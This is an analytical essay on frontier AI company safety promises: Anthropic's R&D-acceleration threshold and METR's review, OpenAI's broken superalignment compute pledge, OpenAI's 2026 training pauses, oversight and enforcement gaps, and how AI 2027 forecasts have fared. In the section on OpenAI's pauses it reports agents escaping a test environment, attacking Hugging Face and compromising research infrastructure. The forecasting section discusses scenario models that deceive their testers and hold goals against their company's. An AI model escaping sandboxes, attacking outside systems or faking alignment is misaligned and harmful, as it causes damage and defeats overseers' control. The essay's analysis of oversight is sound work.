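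In the public version, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports this as a comparison with research done without AI, which differs slightly from the comparison the threshold requires. In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and METR got 1.97 from one leading indicator. Brinsa adds, in Anthropic's favor, that the company thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

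Nobody can measure acceleration precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR's later estimate had a wide margin of error. Readers who saw "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have assumed that Anthropic was comfortably below the threshold, but the company's figures could not establish whether it was below the threshold at all. In its November review, METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

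Outsiders learned this on November 5, 113 days after the date the report covered. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made as much progress in those 113 days as it would previously have made in about seven months. An early warning is much less useful when the public hears it that late.

In the same week, according to Cotra, Anthropic stated in its stock-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold of dramatically accelerated progress. Companies have a different incentive in these filings than in safety reports, because investors can sue if a filing leaves out an important risk. Filings therefore tend to include many warnings about things that may never happen. Anthropic's statement is good evidence that its lawyers took the possibility seriously, but weaker evidence of how close the company thought it was to the threshold.

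### Has Anthropic already crossed it?

Cotra argued on November 6 that it had. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, so the argument rests on what METR published and on the wording of Anthropic's policy.

Anthropic could meet the threshold by having models that can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Nobody seems to think it has such models, and METR found that AI still needed people for the most important parts of model training.

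The dispute is about "dramatic acceleration", which requires that Anthropic observe or expect as much progress in one year as two years would have brought before. If effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, for example, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic also notes that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. METR judged overall that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, which puts the company right at the threshold.

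The baseline makes the condition stricter than it looks. METR compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy uses the fastest pace over at least three generations of models, from before AI contributed much to research. That fastest pace can't be lower than the average. AECI was rising by about 29 points a year in October, against an average of about 15, so on AECI alone METR's central estimate falls slightly short of a doubling at best. If the fastest three-generation pace had reached 18 points a year, the acceleration would be only a factor of 1.6.

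Cotra could answer that AECI was only part of METR's evidence. Most of what METR found informative is redacted, and METR took it into account in its overall judgment of about 2. Anthropic's policy also counts a doubling that the company only expects. Estimates have been rising, too. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, gave a speedup of at least 1.5. However, METR's team did not all agree on a doubling, and its estimate falls to 1.4 when models from every developer are included. The policy doesn't specify whether "the fastest rate we've observed" refers to Anthropic's models or to every developer's.

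It must also be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to AI automating research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. This is the easiest condition to meet, because it requires only plausibility and METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. But Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor, and that the staff had no consensus on AI's share. Someone who thought the main cause was hiring or a late gain from reinforcement learning could still accept that AI was plausibly a substantial cause.

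The full policy also requires that the acceleration make even greater acceleration seem likely if the trend continues, a condition Cotra's summary omits. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year, and Cotra expects the acceleration to compound. The acceleration might not compound if good ideas become harder to find as quickly as AI gets better at finding them. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders have little to test either view against.

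Anthropic has not announced that it has met the threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. As responsible scaling officer, he makes the judgment calls on what the policy means and approves each risk report with the chief executive. Formally, the threshold counts as met only when the company determines that it is, so Cotra could be right about the facts even if Anthropic has made no such determination.

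The public evidence suggests a roughly even chance that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by October, and a somewhat lower chance that it had done so with the July models. There is a good argument for treating the threshold as crossed, because an early warning should go off before anyone is certain, and a false alarm would mainly mean extra work and an outside review for Anthropic. But the policy doesn't specify how sure Anthropic has to be that progress has doubled, so it leaves the question open.

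Each of Anthropic's risk reports must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. The next one is due by mid-February 2027.

### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

Promises about resources should be easier to check than thresholds, since a company knows how it uses its chips. The best-known one, made by OpenAI, went badly. In July 2023 the company set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run many copies of it. OpenAI said it was dedicating 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to this work over the four years.

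The announcement set a goal of building the researcher, which OpenAI could miss however hard it tried. It also promised the team a share of OpenAI's chips, and keeping that promise was up to the company. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs.

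OpenAI published no accounts showing whether it kept the compute promise, and the wording gave it some leeway. The pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, which was a fixed amount, so if the company's total grew tenfold, the pledge would have required only 2% of the new total. OpenAI could also have planned to provide most of the compute near the end of the four years. But it dissolved the team after ten months, which makes such a plan hard to believe, so a grader should record the promise as very probably broken.

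The goal has not expired, because its four years end in July 2027. OpenAI now expects to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it wrote in its September report that such a system could also do alignment research. If OpenAI meets the new date but not the old one, it will have its automated alignment researcher about eight months late, and without the team that was going to build it.

A better promise about safety compute would state what total the percentage refers to, and the company would report on it regularly. OpenAI gave a figure of this kind in its August announcement, reporting that monitoring its AI agents takes roughly 20% as much inference compute as the work being monitored. Outsiders could ask for the same figure every quarter. METR's planned check of how Anthropic divided its compute would have been a stronger test, but the company dropped it.

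### What happened when OpenAI paused

OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 are better documented. A group of its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service its training runs used to execute code and brought it back with heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. Work on Astra, its strongest model, continued in part, but most of the computing power for Astra's reinforcement learning up to August 6 went to testing the new safety and security measures.

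On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities and required the model to run in more secure environments. Over the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that total GPU use fell by only about 2%. For a 17.2% rise to replace 85% of a 59.2% fall, the other models must have started with about 2.9 times as many GPUs as Astra. For every 100 GPUs in use at the start, Astra's number would have dropped from about 25 to 10, while the others' rose from about 75 to 87.

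The restriction seems to have done what OpenAI wanted for safety, since fewer GPUs ran the most dangerous model and those that did were in more secure environments. It barely reduced the amount of research, because staff moved to other models. Methods they developed there could improve Astra once the restrictions ended. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes the figures as a measure of what a restriction achieves "inside one company that wanted it to work".

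The data cover only one week and only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analyzed, and Astra's allocation had already fallen sharply after July 20. A GPU training an older model may also contribute less to progress than one training Astra, so research could have slowed by more than 2%. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on August 18, and that delay might have set research back further than the GPU count suggests.

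Even so, a promise to pause one model shouldn't count as a promise to slow down. A company that wants that credit should limit its total research compute or announce how it will use the idle chips. OpenAI similarly writes that discussions of the pace of AI should cover how companies use compute affected by new controls. The later pause, from September 20 to October 1, was broader because it covered training and evaluation of all OpenAI's strongest models. That left fewer obvious other uses for the compute, though staff could still have worked on weaker models.

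It is less clear whether OpenAI kept the promise in its framework. The April 2025 version required it to halt further development of a model with Critical capabilities until it had specified safeguards for that level. In August 2026 OpenAI paused many Astra workloads but allowed those that met its new security requirements to continue. Whether it kept its promise depends on whether those requirements counted as the missing safeguards or were only a stopgap. Kahn reports that the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model with a Critical rating, in early September, about four weeks after finding the first evidence. That was a short time to write the standard, meet it and check that it had done so.

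OpenAI announced the two-week pause on August 18, after it had ended, and published the compute data on September 6, so outsiders could not check the pause while it was happening. Still, the data let them assess it much better than anyone could assess the 2023 pledge, and they include the unflattering 85% figure.

### Who can hold a company to its promises?

METR's work for Anthropic in 2026 shows how much an outside reviewer's independence depends on the terms of the review. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. For an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote the first draft of a summary, which Anthropic could edit. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact only non-public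 information, and METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

A reviewer who knows about a veto may soften a criticism in advance, even if the veto is never used. Although the November terms are the best of these, they still gave readers METR's conclusions but little of the evidence for them. METR noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

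Anthropic's policy has stronger rules for a full external review. Reviewers would see a nearly unredacted report and could criticize the company freely as long as they kept its secrets. They would also have to judge whether the public redactions were reasonable. But the policy requires this review only if Anthropic has concluded that a model is past the automated research threshold and the report on that model is heavily redacted. If Anthropic concludes that a model hasn't crossed the threshold, it doesn't have to let an outsider check. To its credit, Anthropic invited METR in anyway, but it could decline to next time.

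The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can close this gap by requesting an external review at any time. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that it did not request one for the August report. Employees are another check, because at least 200 must receive each report unredacted, and any of them can object if the public version hides something important. Until July, Anthropic's policy included a promise to give the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said it narrowed the group because some of the information is very sensitive and the company is growing.

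None of these people can force Anthropic to do anything. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants the companies' frameworks to become mandatory, with auditors, governments and international bodies enforcing them. OpenAI has also said the law should require companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But each company writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic handles its SB 53 duties in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking a promise in that policy would not necessarily break the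 law.

The law as passed also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, so the duties that apply to each new frontier model may not cover them. A threshold based on training compute can miss models that are stronger because of better algorithms rather than larger training runs, which is the kind of progress Anthropic's own threshold is meant to detect.

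Congress could see the redacted evidence without passing a new law by subpoenaing Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed with Mowshowitz's support. A committee could read METR's full report in private and question the people who wrote it, without giving competitors the technical details. The committee might find the question as hard to settle as METR did, but Anthropic would no longer decide which evidence the government could see.

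## Grading AI 2027 against events

A scenario with dozens of dated details is certain to be wrong about some of them, so it is more useful to ask how far events have departed from it, and in which direction, than to grade it pass or fail like a company's promise. The AI Futures Project checked AI 2027 against events several times in 2026. In February it found that progress was well behind the scenario, but by November it thought one important part was ahead.

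### How the authors measure the pace

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) describe a four-step method in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Forecasters write a detailed scenario, wait a while, and compare events with it. If events are roughly following the scenario, the forecasters estimate how fast, then adjust the dates in the rest of it to match. Adjusting the dates doesn't help if events have gone in another direction.

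The "pace of progress" multiplier measures how fast events are moving relative to the AI 2027 scenario. At 1, events are on schedule, and at 0.5 they are moving half as fast.

Company valuations are a simple example. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI got there in October. The rise took about six months instead of about two and a half, so the pace was 2.5/6, or roughly 0.4 times the scenario's. A few months after the February grading, the authors thought valuations were about on trend again. A private company's valuation jumps when the company sells shares and stays flat in between, so the measured pace depends heavily on the date of the check.

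Progress was slower still on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software bugs. The best score was 72% at the start, and AI 2027 predicted 85% by mid-2025. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about 0.2 times the predicted pace if the predicted path was a straight line. Forecasters in the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also overestimated progress, expecting 88% by the end of 2025 when the result was 81%.

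### Stretching the rest of the story

In AI 2027, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence spans 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after April 2025. At 65% of that pace, it would run from about 32 months (21/0.65) to 51 months (33/0.65) after April 2025, or from late 2027 to mid-2029.

Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this was slightly too early, because they expected companies' computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future. Using their newer forecasting model to account for this slowdown, they estimated that the takeoff would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

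Stretching the path also lengthens the takeoff from 12 months to more than 18, which is harder to justify. The takeoff in the scenario is fast because AIs do the research, and slow benchmark progress in 2025 is weak evidence about how fast AIs would do that research. If the takeoff began in December 2027 but still took a year, superintelligence would arrive in December 2028, about seven months earlier than the stretched path implies.

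### February 2026: about 65%

Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall grade for 2025 was about 65%. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Counting equally gave higher figures because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. If the seven compute predictions all had a pace of 1, and the other eight, in four categories of two, all had a pace of 0.55, the average over all 15 predictions would be 0.76, but the average over the five categories would be only 0.64. Lifland and Kokotajlo seem right to have preferred the category average, which lowered their own grade. They chose it because they were less sure about what AI could do with a given amount of compute than about how much compute there would be, and because they could track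 abilities directly.

OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario. Time horizons are harder to grade because the authors published a graph that contained an error. METR's 80% horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the authors' April 2025 model. The comparison with the model is a better test of what the authors thought, while the comparison with the graph is a better test of what they told readers.

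The main exception on compute was the size of training runs. In the story, OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1 in late 2025 with about 200 times as much computation as GPT-4. Lifland and Kokotajlo were very unsure, but their best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, whereas 200 times the usual estimate for GPT-4 is about 4 × 10^27. Companies seem to have kept fairly close to the scenario's path on coding without training runs of the size it assumed. An average pace hides this, because better-than-expected algorithms can offset a shortfall in compute.

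### August 2026: 70% to 90%

In April the AI Futures Project wrote that coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. By July a preliminary analysis had raised the overall grade to about 75%. In August the project gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which metrics it included and how it combined them.

The project calculated that at 75% of the scenario's pace, a company would reach the Automated Coder milestone in mid-2027. The calculation takes the scenario's date for the milestone to be the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, it would take 28 months (21/0.75), until August 2027. The full range would run from about March to October 2027. At a pace of 60%, which Kokotajlo also considered, the milestone would come in early 2028.

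AI 2027's largest error was about public attention. The survey chosen to measure how much people cared about AI showed no increase. The project wrote that AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier and wondered whether it should have chosen a different measure. The survey is probably better evidence than that impression, since people who work on AI mostly meet others who follow it. But public attention has little effect on how quickly AI improves, so it shouldn't count toward an average that the project uses to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. Leaving it out would have raised the average pace.

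The other weak point was uplift, the effect of AI on the speed of AI software research. It scored only 17% in February, mainly because the forecasters had revised their estimate of its starting value. Suppose they thought in April 2025 that AI was making research 1.2 times as fast, and predicted 1.4 by the end of the year. They later revise the April figure to 1.05 and estimate 1.25 for December. Uplift rose by 0.2, as predicted, but ended only 0.05 above the original starting value, so the measured pace is 25% of the prediction.

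These figures are invented, but they illustrate a real effect that makes the uplift score easy to misread. Uplift was lower than AI 2027 had predicted, but it was not growing at a sixth of the predicted speed. The project acknowledged in August that a pace describes this error less naturally than it does the others.

### November 2026: five months ahead

Three months later, events seemed furthest ahead of the scenario on uplift, which had been its weak point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed this assessment. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred from these two numbers that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast.

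Their figure matches 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74, since speedups multiply. Crediting AI with 80% of the extra speed instead would give 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8, so the choice of formula matters little. The uncertainty in METR's estimate matters far more. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of 1.3 or 3, and with the same 80% share those give AI-driven speedups of 1.2 and 2.4. METR's estimate using models from all developers is 1.4, which gives an AI-driven speedup of 1.3.

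A 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress is also much larger than a 1.7-fold gain in researchers' productivity. By Redwood Research's formula, that productivity gain would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

According to Lifland and colleagues, an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 is five months ahead of AI 2027. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also puts events several months ahead, but it relies on the same METR assessment, so it is not independent support.

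The length of the lead depends on how an overall speedup is converted to the multipliers in AI 2027, which apply only to algorithmic progress. AI 2027 counts algorithmic progress as about half of all AI progress, so an overall speedup of 1.7 corresponds to an algorithmic multiplier of 2.4 (0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 = 1.7). OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. It would pass 2.4 in the autumn of 2026 if it grew steadily in between, or in January 2027 if it jumped when Agent-2 arrived. On this rough conversion, Anthropic was zero to three months ahead of the scenario in October. The five-month figure must come from a different comparison. Either way, AI-driven acceleration no longer looks like the part of AI 2027 that is furthest behind.

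### Behind on benchmarks, ahead on acceleration

The August and November results are surprisingly far apart. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the 19 months from April 2025 to November 2026 cover only about 14 months of the story, up to June 2026. A five-month lead instead puts November 2026 at April 2027 in the story, ten months later.

Both could be right because they measure different things. Benchmark scores show how capable AI has become, while acceleration shows how fast it is improving, so AI can be less capable than forecast while improving faster than forecast. AI 2027 also assumed that large speedups would require more capable AI than they apparently did. In its scenario, speed and independence rise together, but real researchers have got a lot of work out of unreliable agents.

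The five-month lead on acceleration doesn't extend to the whole scenario, so moving all the later events forward by five months would be a mistake. If every part of the scenario had arrived five months early, some company would have had a superhuman coder by October 2026. In that month, OpenAI's agents were finishing only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human help. The lead does affect the speed of the next stage, because faster research should soon produce better models if the acceleration lasts.

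Part of the gap also comes from better evidence. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made coding about twice as fast. Even if that speedup had applied to all research labor, overall progress would have been only about 1.3 times as fast under Redwood Research's formula. The overall speedup probably didn't rise from 1.3 to METR's 1.7 in three months, so either the August estimate was too low or METR's is too high. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because much of METR's evidence is redacted.

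*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had already lowered the forecast of how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding. It says this was a large part of why the new model gave later dates than the old one. If METR is right, the original scenario was closer to the truth on this point than the revision.

### Hits, misses and easy calls

AI 2027 is mostly prose, which its authors graded separately. The table gives the main results from their February and August reviews, with a rough judgment of how hard each prediction was to make in April 2025.

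| In AI 2027 | What happened | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI personal assistants arrive in mid-2025 but struggle to find users | Right: OpenAI's ChatGPT agent came out in July 2025 and did not catch on widely | Easy, since OpenAI already had a weaker one |
| Coding agents begin to transform programming in 2025 | Mostly right, though people seldom ran them through Slack or Teams, as in the story | Moderate |
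| Developers train models to follow a written specification | Right | None, since companies already did this |
| No more unprompted outbursts as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 | Unclear: the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of users' prompts | Moderate |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | Wrong: the lead was 0 to 2 months | Hard |
| AI automates much of the coding at AI companies in early 2026 | Right | Hard |
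| China brings its AI projects together and makes computing power a priority in mid-2026 | Wrong, as far as outsiders can tell | Hard |
| China's best models are about six months behind | Roughly right | Moderate |
| The leading company can keep out criminal hackers and disgruntled insiders | Probably wrong | Hard |

The most impressive hit is the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation". When AI 2027 was written, the best model had a time horizon of about an hour, and many programmers saw AI as better autocomplete. The authors described the next section, "China Wakes Up", as more of a miss. They aren't experts on China, but they thought they would probably have heard if the government had combined the country's AI projects.

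Some of these verdicts are less certain than they look. The project used the Epoch Capabilities Index to put the gap between American and Chinese models at about seven months, but another copy of the same post says four. On security, the project thought companies might do better if graded only on whether someone could steal a model, but it doubted that either Anthropic or OpenAI was secure against its own AI agents. OpenAI did discover in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog questioned whether any company was in the lead, since each was ahead in different areas. If the reader is right, the length of the lead depends on which ability the grader picks.

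Most of the clear misses in AI 2027 concern what companies and governments would do, and its predictions about what AI would be able to do were more accurate. The later parts of the story depend on institutional decisions, since a committee vote determines which of the two endings happens and both endings depend on how China responds. A good record on coding agents is therefore little reason to trust the scenario's predictions about the vote or China's response.

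### Grading your own scenario

The people who wrote AI 2027's predictions also chose the metrics, estimated the values that nobody can observe, and assigned the grades. OpenAI's research intern goal has the same problem. Self-grading seems to have affected the qualitative grades more than the numerical ones. For example, they accepted the prediction about coding agents because its "spirit" was correct, although the detail about Slack and Teams was wrong. A stricter grader could have called that half right. For the numerical grades, they chose the less flattering average and published a spreadsheet that others can check.

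Changing the metrics is a more serious problem. Between February and August, the project stopped counting its mid-2025 benchmark predictions and its late-2025 compute predictions. It also began estimating uplift separately for public models and companies' internal models, and it left out China's largest computing budget for lack of data. The project had a reason to drop old predictions, since it wants to know how fast AI is moving now. But removing the SWE-bench prediction, which had one of the worst results in February, would tend to raise the grade, while removing compute predictions that were on pace would tend to lower it.

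Readers therefore can't tell how much of the rise from 65% to between 70% and 90% reflects faster progress. The project could fix this by publishing two grades, one covering all predictions since April 2025 and one covering only the latest period. Failed predictions should count permanently toward the first. When the project revises a baseline, it could score uplift against both the original starting value and the new one, to separate errors about the past from errors about the trend.

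Outside graders have reached quite different results, partly because they graded different things. *Checking in on AI-2027*, from the autumn of 2025, found that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September. It describes this as a delay of weeks, not months, and notes that these were the easiest predictions to verify. Five months of predicted progress therefore took about six, a pace of about 83%, which is faster than the forecasters' own estimate for 2025. If that pace continued, the delay would grow to about four months by the takeoff, which would start in about May 2027 instead of January.

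Naam is much harsher, finding that the time horizons in AI 2027, at an 80% success rate, are 111 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and 114 times as long as those inside Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied.

Naam's result doesn't contradict the authors' finding that time horizons were about on pace, because that finding compared a forecast of METR's test with results on the same test. Naam compared the forecast with employees' tasks, which are messier and sometimes impossible as written. If Naam is right, AI 2027 predicted the test well but was wrong about what high scores would mean for real work. That would be a serious error, since its scenario needs AIs that can do the work. But a hundredfold shortfall in ability is hard to reconcile with a doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic,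 unless agents with horizons of a few minutes can be extremely useful to people who supervise them closely.

### What the grades leave out

Some of the most important claims in AI 2027 can't be graded yet. In the story's late 2025, OpenBrain tells the government that its model is aligned, but its own researchers can't tell whether the model is committed to honesty or has only learned to pass the tests. Both possibilities would produce the same behavior in 2025. Graders can check related details, such as whether models flatter users or hide failures in staged tests, but a correct prediction about flattery is weak evidence about the goals a much more capable AI would have.

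Grading AI 2027 by its overall pace can make the scenario seem better tested than it is, because the grade mostly reflects revenue, benchmarks and compute, which provide new numbers every few months. The claim that Agent-4's goals would conflict with its company's is not part of that grade, although the race ending depends on it.

The pace also doesn't account for how likely Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the scenario was. They wrote that making it concrete meant "depicting one of many possible futures", and they considered this one faster than most, so they expected events to fall behind it. At publication, their medians for a superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2030, while the scenario's date was March 2027. That date was 23 months after publication, compared with 39 months for mid-2028 and 63 for mid-2030. An even pace toward those medians would therefore have been 37% (23/63) to 59%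 (23/39) of the scenario's pace.

The headline grades of 65% and then 70% to 90% mean that progress has been slower than in the AI 2027 scenario but faster than the authors' medians implied, if the authors expected the delay to be spread evenly. They may instead have expected AI to stay close to the scenario at first and hit obstacles later, which would make the good early pace less surprising. A grader who looked only at the scenario would conclude that the authors had been too aggressive, when their actual forecasts may have been too cautious.

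Forecasters whose scenario looks accurate can still have assigned poor probabilities. Less than three months before the November update, even the most aggressive version of the authors' forecasting model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. If METR's central estimate is right, the model missed badly on the same question where the scenario did well. A forecaster who said 20% would have given the outcome at least five times the probability. METR's estimate is uncertain, however, and the true speedup may be well below 1.7, which would make the model's error smaller and the scenario's success less impressive.

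## Forecasting arrival dates and revising them

Forecasting when AI will automate research requires guessing how capable AI is now, how fast it is improving and what level of capability counts as automating research. The model that gave the 1.7-fold speedup less than a 4% chance has dozens of parameters, but simpler methods show how much the forecast date depends on these guesses.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

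The simplest method extends the trend in METR's graph until it reaches tasks so long that an AI able to do them could replace a company's software engineers. Such an AI would meet the Automated Coder (AC) milestone. Nobody knows how long those tasks are. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was one year and Lifland's was 125 years, both at 80% reliability.

METR's November results imply an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours for the best public model. With 2,000 hours in a working year, a one-year horizon is 8.5 doublings away and a 125-year horizon is 15.5 doublings away.

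| Horizon that counts as AC | Date if every doubling takes 3.6 months | Date if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | June 2029 | August 2028 |
| 125 working years | July 2031 | April 2029 |

The choice of horizon moves the forecast arrival date by 25 months if the doubling time stays constant, but by less than eight months if the doublings get shorter.

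Lifland argues that doublings should get shorter because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. An AI that can run a century-long project presumably has few new skills left to learn. But doublings of 3.6 months, 3.24 months, 2.92 months and so on never add up to more than 36 months, so AI would reach an infinite horizon by November 2029. AI's current horizon therefore has little effect on the forecast. If the best model's 80% horizon were one minute instead of 5.4 hours, the August 2028 date would slip by less than nine months, compared with 30 months if doublings were steady.

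The model behind AI 2027's dates relied partly on a curve of this kind. In June 2025 the writer titotal published a long critique of the model, and also objected to how it handled speedups from AI along the way and to a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. titotal's broader complaint was that AI 2027 presented itself as a forecast based on rigorous modeling. Lifland released an improved version of the model while titotal was writing, but titotal thought most of the objections still stood.

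Lifland replied that the case for accelerating growth was much stronger at long horizons, so he made the acceleration start later, though he wasn't sure this was the right way to model it. He still found the speedups along the way intuitively reasonable. A year later he conceded more. His own median for a superhuman coder had been 2030, while the model gave December 2028. He had chosen the later date because he suspected the model had flaws he hadn't found, and by August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. But by November he expected AI to take over all of AI research in 2027, earlier than the model's date for coding alone. titotal was right that the model was fragile, but that fragility could have made its date too late as well as too early.

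### Extending the uplift trend

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to AC. By August 2026 they had come to prefer extrapolating coding uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference.

Kokotajlo's median guesses were that coding uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log2(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so AC would arrive in May 2028. Other starting values and growth rates give quite different dates.

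| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.2 | 3.5 months | July 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |

The forecast date depends much less on the threshold chosen for AC. The full model sets this threshold at an uplift of 32 instead of 20, which adds less than four months. This low sensitivity is the method's main advantage over time horizons, for which two people on the same team chose thresholds that differed by a factor of 125.

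Its main weakness is that the faster growth rate comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo argued that staff probably exaggerate, but that this wouldn't affect the growth rate much unless the exaggeration was increasing. He still chose a doubling time of five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

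His argument holds only if staff exaggerate the gain by a constant factor, such as always reporting twice the true gain, because the error then cancels out. If they instead overstate their total speed by half, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, a reported uplift of 1.25 would mean a true uplift of 0.83, which is a slowdown, and a reported uplift of 4 would mean 2.7. Uplift minus 1 would then start below zero, so it would have no doubling time.

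### Extending the revenue trend

The third method is based on revenue. The forecasters fit a curve relating the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and guess how much revenue a company would have when it reached AC. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was rising at about 15 points a year in August. They expected revenue growth to slow, with a central estimate of five- to sevenfold a year.

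Suppose a company will reach AC when its revenue is 30 times what it is now. At tenfold annual growth that would take 18 months, and at sixfold growth 23 months. If the requirement were 100 times current revenue, sixfold growth would take 31 months. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it is a less direct measure of coding ability. It also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers, and a company could automate its own coding before most customers had worked out how to use the same model.

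Kokotajlo was struck that the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods "independently" gave nearly the same date for AC, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person guessed the inputs for all three methods. Each method only sets the capability level that counts as AC, and the same model of AI progress then turns that level into a date, so an error in the model would move all three dates together. The authors also admit that they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

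### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model is built around a feedback loop in which better AI does more research and that research produces better AI. The model also accounts for computing power for experiments and growth in training compute.

In the first stage, AIs take over a growing share of coding until they reach AC. In the second, their research taste improves until they reach SAR, the superhuman AI researcher. In the third, their taste keeps improving past human level, and they reach TED-AI and then superintelligence. In August the authors added a delay, because a new algorithm helps only after the company has used it to train a model. The delay made very fast takeoffs less likely.

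The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve whose upper limit is 105% by default. The limit is above 100% so that the curve reaches 100% at a definite capability level. If the curve leveled off at 100%, it would never reach it, and some coding would always need people. The authors think AIs will eventually be able to do all coding, which is reasonable, but the choice of 105% is somewhat arbitrary.

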